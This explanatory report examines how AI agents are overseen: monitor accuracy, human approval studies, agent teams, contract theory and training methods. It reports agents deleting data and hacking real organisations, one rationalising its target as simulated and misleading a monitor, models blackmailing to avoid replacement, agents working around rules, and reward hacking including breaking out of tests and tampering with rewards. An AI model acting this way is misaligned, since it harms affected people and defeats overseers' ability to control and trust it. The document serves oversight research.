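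At those rates, and with one harmful action in 100,000, the monitor would raise about 4,000 false alarms for every eight real ones. Claude Code can tolerate this because a false alarm usually costs the agent one more attempt and nobody has to look at it. If every flag ended the task, and wrong flags were independent, a harmless task with 200 checked actions would end early with probability

$$1 - 0.996^{200} \approx 55\%$$

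In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to the action. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the code's history, which the user had never mentioned. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. Apparently the monitor, like the agent, has trouble judging what a task includes when the user hasn't spelled it out.

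### Testing monitors on the 2026 incidents

When Anthropic reassessed the hacking exercises in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, it also tested which of its monitors would have caught the break-ins if the monitors had been running. The test covered three of the four incidents.

| Agent | Actions the Claude Code monitor would have blocked | Result from a monitor that reviews records afterwards |
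|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the agent's reasoning removed |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the agent had written about the harm |

A separate set of classifiers, which stop customers from using Claude for hacking, would have blocked all three. They reacted within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the prompts described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each record, including many from before the agent reached the internet. So they detect hacking, whether or not it is in scope, and would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder.

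The Claude Code monitor is meant to judge scope, and Anthropic believes it would have stopped two of the incidents. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after a block. Mythos 5 often tried something similar, which the monitor also blocked. Three consecutive blocks bring in a person. If blocks were independent, any three consecutive actions by Mythos 5 would have a 0.66<sup>3</sup>, or about 29%, chance of all being blocked, so a person would soon have been brought in.

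For the research model, the same calculation gives 0.07<sup>3</sup>, or about one in 3,000. The model rarely resumed its attack after a block, so a single block might have been enough. But on average the first block would have come after about 14 actions, and the damage could have been done by then. Anthropic suggests that this model's work looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the monitor was instructed to allow.

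A monitor with the same 7% chance of flagging each action would have done much better if it had ended the task at its first flag. It would have stopped about nine in ten such runs within 32 actions, since 0.93<sup>32</sup> is about 0.1. Stopping at the first flag suits a hacking test, where a wrongly ended run wastes some computing time, but it suits an office agent less well, as the 55% figure shows.

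The monitor that reviews records afterwards reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Throughout its attack, Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor treated this as true and classified the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the actions and the tool results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The same biased reasoning had led both the agent and the monitor to err.

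Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not have solved the problem. With the research model, the monitor flagged nothing in the actions or tool results, and it would probably have missed the incident if the model had not identified the harm in its reasoning. A company could run one monitor that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, and act on a flag from either. This would catch more incidents but also raise more false alarms.

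Anthropic also reports that the blocking monitors it built after the incidents reliably catch those incidents. This is limited evidence of how well the monitors will work in future, because Anthropic already knew what to look for and the next incident may be of a different kind.

There is also some evidence from ordinary work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another case, somebody asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The monitor blocked both actions, as well as a mass deletion of computing jobs. Fixed limits handle the first two cases badly, because an agent may well need permission to upload files and assign roles. But Anthropic chose to publish these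 three successes, so they don't show how often the monitor fails.

### How well people check

Companies can have a person approve an agent's actions, either instead of a model or in addition to one. Anthropic told NIST that if the person has to approve every action, much of the agent's benefit disappears and the person might as well do the task. The obvious candidates for human approval are actions that no cap can undo, such as disclosing private information.

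Irreversible actions may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If a company required approval only for those, its staff would review 8 of every 1,000 actions. The figure is rough because Claude classified individual calls without seeing the whole task. The remaining actions aren't all safe either, since people may notice a reversible mistake too late to reverse it.

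Claude Code users approved 93% of its requests according to the March article, and 97% according to the August one. Such figures don't prove that users click without reading, though people often cite them as proof. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who objected only to harm would approve 99.999% of actions.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. The monitor's block rate did not change with session length.

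Using both checks would have been only slightly better than using the monitor alone. The monitor caught 937 commands and let 116 through. The testers stopped 6 of those 116, so the two checks together would have caught 943. For a company deciding whether to have a person check the commands a monitor lets through, the 6 in 116 matters more than the 13.6%.

The testers were working in a practice environment and had no code of their own to lose, so engineers working on their own live database would presumably be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product. As evidence, it cites sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those under the monitor. But users mostly chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen it according to the work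 they were doing. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems.

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

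That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the people watching would catch a dangerous action. They most often interrupted to add or correct technical details (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People were also less involved in harder tasks, with some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

### What the approver sees

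Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of plans, according to Anthropic. A plan contains more to disagree with, and many of those rejections are probably about taste. But a plan also shows the purpose of each step, which a command alone does not.

Suppose the sales agent had asked its manager, "Delete the folder exports_old?" With twenty minutes left, the manager would probably have agreed. If the agent had instead explained that the folder held 40 gigabytes, that no other copy existed, that it had not created the files, and that the purpose was to free space for the report, a busy manager could have refused in ten seconds. Claude Code now gives its monitor this sort of evidence in one situation, by showing it the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work. A human approver would benefit from the same information.

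When people check an agent's actions, it matters whether their evidence comes from the agent or from elsewhere. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a dataset with an AI agent and recommended a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts did not know it had been picked at random. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

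The trial shows how easily analysts adopted the agent's preference. It does not show that they accept bad advice, because both options were defensible. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. An approver who has read only the agent's case for an action may therefore add little independent judgment without realizing it. A request for approval should at least include facts that the agent did not select, such as the file system's record of the folder's contents.

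Expertise helps people check an agent's work, but the checking takes time. In a small study reported in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often left parts unfinished so that they could break the task down and examine the agent's output. A company that measures staff by how much they finish would discourage this checking.

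Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems also weakens the skills overseers need. If so, someone who has approved an agent's database changes for two years may be worse at judging them than at the start. The researchers want developers to consider the needs of overseers as important as what agents can do. Their position paper doesn't measure how fast such skills fade in people who supervise agents.

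### When no agent in a team checks the whole

Companies that run agents in teams could have them check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this and several other arrangements. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

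No program could do both. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least

$$\frac{27 \times \$4{,}000 + 73 \times \$500}{100} = \$1{,}445$$

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent's choices with those of a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the two least capable.

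In a second task, involving a news recommender meant to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So even tests of the same team on one kind of work are a poor guide to how it will behave on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The coders mostly kept to their own parts of the program. Compared with a single agent, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to fix it if they did. Staying within an assigned part is usually good behaviour, and the agent that deleted the exports should have done so more, but here it left nobody responsible for the whole program.

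Averaged over the models, the single agents scored 24 points higher on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether each run had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the model that labelled the runs had access to their outcomes, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

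The researchers tried review by separate reviewers, by fellow coders, and by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. Making every coder personally responsible for safety didn't either, and a group chat helped only with some models.

One remedy that worked was to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file in it. This restored the missing testing and fixing. Another was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work, which hardly changed how much the agents tested but seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts. Each remedy helped unevenly on its own. Together they brought the teams back to about the single agent's level on the sepsis task, and on the news task with every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams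 stayed 8 points below.

The study covers only Claude models, and it takes the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the target, though a hospital might want a different balance. But the remedy also worked for a very different task. When teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, an ethics lead outside the chain of command raised their ethics scores above those of a single agent. Unlike the reviewers, the lead had both the job of judging the whole result and the authority to change it.

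## Training agents to stop or ask when instructions run out

A safety lead helps a team of agents because it has the authority to deal with problems that nobody was assigned to handle. Economists have studied the same gap in contracts since the 1980s. No contract covers everything that can happen, so somebody needs the right to decide what to do in the cases it leaves out.

### Who decides what the contract leaves out

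The economist Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize for his work on contracts. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) traces part of that work to the summer of 1983, when he and Sanford Grossman realised they had been assuming that contracts were complete. Real contracts are ambiguous and omit important things. Grossman and Hart called the right to decide matters a contract leaves out the residual control right, and concluded that owning an asset means holding that right over it.

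In Hart's example, a power plant has a long-term contract to buy coal from the mine next door. Ten years in, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract doesn't mention it. The mine's owner decides what to dig, so the mine can supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to produce but more expensive to burn. If the power company had bought the mine, it could have ordered cleaner coal. But the mine's manager would then have needed permission to try new ideas, and would have had less reason to come up with them. Grossman and Hart modelled this trade-off in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended the model to many assets and workers in 1990.

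An instruction to an agent is incomplete in the same way. Nobody meant to let the agent with the sales report decide what happened to the old exports, but it had permission to delete them, so in practice it did decide. In the terms of the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, the company kept formal authority over the exports, the right to make a decision, but had given the agent real authority, the ability to carry it out.

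Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this theory to reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour in training. They argue that a reward function, like a contract, will routinely omit things its designers care about, because designers can't think of every situation or measure everything they value. In one of their examples, a robot earns points for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot ignores it, because the vase doesn't affect its score. A person paid per box would walk around the vase, even though their contract doesn't mention vases either.

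The person relies on implied terms, the obligations that law and custom add to a contract. They could lose money, future work or some self-respect by breaking the vase. The robot's designer can't solve the problem by adding a rule about vases, because the right choice depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for an emergency, hardly anyone will care about the vase, unless the patients think it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict which actions a community would condemn, and to treat that as a reason not to take them.

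Their paper predates today's agents, whose models have learned from huge amounts of writing about what people condemn. Predicting what people would condemn now seems easier than getting an agent to act on that prediction. Most of the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested recognised, when asked, that their attack would hurt real people, but this had too little effect on what they did.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest dividing residual control rights, meaning the rights to decide what instructions don't cover, between agents and people. Agents would make urgent local decisions, such as swerving to avoid a crash, and routine decisions with limited risk. People would decide on long-term strategy, new tasks that require value judgments, and anything with serious or irreversible safety risks. When unsure, an agent would refer the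 decision to a person.

Some decisions fit several of these categories. Freeing disk space is routine, but it becomes urgent twenty minutes before a deadline and irreversible if it means deleting the only copy of a file. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) considers a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, and asks when the agent should seek the user's consent. Much of that task consists of new decisions, and if the agent asked about all of them, the user would end up running the business.

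### When to act, ask or stop

A rough calculation can help when the categories conflict. Let $V$ be the value of finishing the task, $p$ the probability that the next action does harm, $H$ the cost of that harm, and $c$ the cost of asking, including the delay. Assume at first that the person who answers always decides correctly. The expected values are

$$\text{act: } V - pH \qquad\quad \text{ask: } (1-p)V - c \qquad\quad \text{stop: } 0$$

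Asking is better than acting when $p(H - V) > c$.

Suppose a sales report delivered on time is worth $200, a question takes $10 of the manager's time, and losing the only copy of important records costs $50,000. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of such a loss is above about one in 5,000. If one old folder in 100 contains something important, the risk for the exports is far above that threshold. The table compares this case with three variations.

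| What the agent wants to delete | Act | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old exports, no other copy | −$300 | $188 | $0 |
| Its own temporary files, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss | $199.50 | $190 | $0 |
| Old exports, but a bin keeps them for a year, so a mistake costs $500 | $195 | $188 | $0 |
| Old exports, no other copy, and a manager who refuses only 13.6% of harmful requests | −$300 | −$242 | $0 |

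The bin makes asking unnecessary, which is another reason to make actions reversible. The last row uses the refusal rate of the paid testers in Anthropic's approval experiment. If the manager is that inattentive, asking is hardly better than acting, and the agent should stop. Asking would be better than stopping only if the manager refused at least 62% of harmful deletions.

If the manager is on a plane, the agent can only act or stop. It should act only if the chance of harm is below $V/H$, or 0.4%. The chance is higher than that here, so it should leave the exports alone. When a car is about to crash, however, the agent should act without asking, because the delay could do more harm than any mistake the agent is likely to make.

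The calculation depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. If the agent estimated the risk for the exports at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, it would delete them without asking. Biased reasoning produces such errors. When Mythos 5 was asked to justify its attack, for example, it lowered its estimate of the chance that its target was real. The agent may also be unable to estimate $H$ because it has no information about the legal dispute. It would do better to assume that a file it didn't create might matter to somebody.

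Miehling and colleagues also worry that many low-risk decisions can add up to a large risk. Suppose an agent deletes one of three copies of a file each month to save space. The first two deletions do no harm, but the third removes the last copy, and a check that considers only the latest deletion may not detect this.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

Developers could train a model on thousands of examples in which an agent correctly acts, asks or stops. But any list of examples is incomplete, just as a contract is. Developers could also train the model on the reasons behind the right choices, in the hope that it will apply them to situations the examples don't cover.

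Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to reduce the behaviour found in *Agentic Misalignment*, where models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models, because Anthropic had built these models before publishing the blackmail scenario. They mainly measured how often the models misbehaved, on average, in three kinds of fictional scenario, which tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

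The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used extra instructions to generate new responses, and removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions told the AI to admit uncertainty, work openly within the rules and leave final decisions to people. These responses explained why the AI was refusing, whereas many of the earlier ones had ignored the temptation. Training on them cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

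Three million tokens of examples in which an AI advised a user on an ethical dilemma worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Because the AI was only giving advice, it had no tools to misuse and nothing to gain. The result depended on the quality of the answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

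Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader set of automated audits that the researchers had kept separate. In one such audit, the model trained on advice did better overall than models trained on the smaller or larger set of test-like scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

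Kutasov and colleagues think that blackmail was one symptom of a wider gap in training. Nearly all of the earlier safety training consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. They believe that when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI. Training on scenarios like the test can stop the blackmail without closing this gap. A model can score well by learning to recognise a tempting secret in an email, which doesn't help when the problem is a full disk. Such training also makes the test less useful, because a good score is no longer strong evidence of how the model will behave in other situations.

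The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. Related work from May 2026, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that teaching a model the content of its behavioural guidelines helps later training carry over to new situations.

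These results are promising, but they come from one company's models, and Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why the methods work. Resisting blackmail is also different from noticing that a folder might matter to someone. Anthropic has used these methods on every commercial model since Opus 4.5, presumably including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which later broke into real organisations' systems.

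*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, who studies the internal workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, and it appears in a post about research priorities, where it also helps explain why the team wants to study generalisation. But it fits the incidents better than the blackmail results alone would.

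The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carries over surprisingly well, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. A company choosing a model should therefore want results from tests the developer did not train for, preferably long tasks with obstacles.

### Failing a task instead of working around the rules

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, is stricter about obstacles. It requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and above the model's capability and autonomy. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft wants the document to guide model development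 from 2027. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it.

Microsoft's rule would settle the airline case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a passenger's cabin to get around a ban on changing basic economy flights. Under the rule, the model should have told the passenger that it couldn't change the flight. That would have left the passenger worse off, and it might have left the airline worse off too if it was happy to sell the upgrade.

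Suppose a rule blocks a company's agents in 50 of every 1,000 tasks, each task is worth $200, and the agents could finish all 50 by working around the rule. Failing those tasks costs the company $10,000. If five of the workarounds would do harm, the rule is worth having when those five would do more than $2,000 of harm on average. The company could recover most of the lost value by having the agents report the obstacle to someone who can grant an exception. Fifty questions at $10 each would cost $500, and approving the 45 harmless workarounds would recover $9,000 worth of work.

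The rule helps less when there is nothing to work around. The agent with the sales report, for example, broke no rule when it deleted the exports. Microsoft could extend the principle to any action the user might not have wanted, but a model that failed whenever it had such a doubt would finish few tasks, and users would probably switch to a less cautious one.

### How rewards can teach workarounds

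Other parts of training may reward the opposite of what a code of conduct requires. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages it. Much of an agent's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Suppose a training task is impossible because a file is missing. The grader, an automated program, gives one point for a result that passes its test and nothing otherwise. A model that stops and reports the missing file gets nothing. A model that fakes the file gets a point unless the grader notices. If the grader notices with probability $d$ and deducts $k$ points when it does, the average score for faking is

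$$(1-d) - dk$$

If the grader catches one fake in ten, the deduction for a caught fake must exceed nine points for stopping to score better than faking. Giving half a point for an honest stop lowers that threshold to four points. But a model with a 40% chance of solving a task would then score better by giving up than by trying.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a similar problem with teachers' pay. Economists have argued that schools may do better to pay a fixed salary than to pay by test scores, because teachers paid by scores will neglect goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Developers might likewise get better agents by rewarding task completion less strongly than they could. Rewarding agents for asking questions also has problems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that willingness to seek human input could be a sign of a well-aligned system, but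 they warn that a system could exploit a simple count of questions by asking about harmless decisions and going ahead with harmful ones without asking.

Good evidence suggests that such rewards matter in practice. Anthropic reports that training environments that allow cheating, or that a model can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training for its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, or earning rewards without doing the intended task. The model had learned to add excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

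Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that could be hacked. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is strong evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to much more serious misbehaviour, though a model should normally be trained on far fewer hackable environments.

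Anthropic suspects that cheating in training contributed to the real incidents, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused them, and Anthropic's later assessment found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. The biased reasoning appeared in training records but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more alignment environments reduced it on a separate test.

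### Can a company rely on training?

Many security engineers would object that a safeguard inside the model is not a safeguard, because nobody can confirm in advance that it will work, even with a perfect test score. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee its safety in other situations.

This is a convincing argument against relying on training alone, but limits outside the model also fail. When they failed in the four Claude incidents, the model's own behaviour was the main remaining thing that could have prevented the harm. Anthropic concluded that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

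Training also affects how often the other safeguards are needed. Suppose an agent oversteps in one task in 1,000, and outside limits stop 99% of those attempts. One task in 100,000 then ends in harm. If better training makes overstepping ten times rarer and the limits still stop 99% of attempts, harm falls to one task in a million. The limits may stop a smaller share, though, because the remaining attempts could be the ones for which the agent has found a persuasive argument, and Mythos 5's arguments also persuaded a monitor.

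Monitors that read an agent's reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This makes good training more important, but also makes it harder to check whether the training worked. Lindsey's team is therefore trying to detect misbehaviour from a model's internal activity instead.

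How much a company should rely on training depends on the action. A hospital can withhold the tool for changing prescriptions, and no training result so far would justify letting an agent use it without a doctor's approval. But an agent that emails a shop's customers can promise to pay for their lost data without any special tool, so unless someone checks every email, the shop depends largely on training to prevent such promises.
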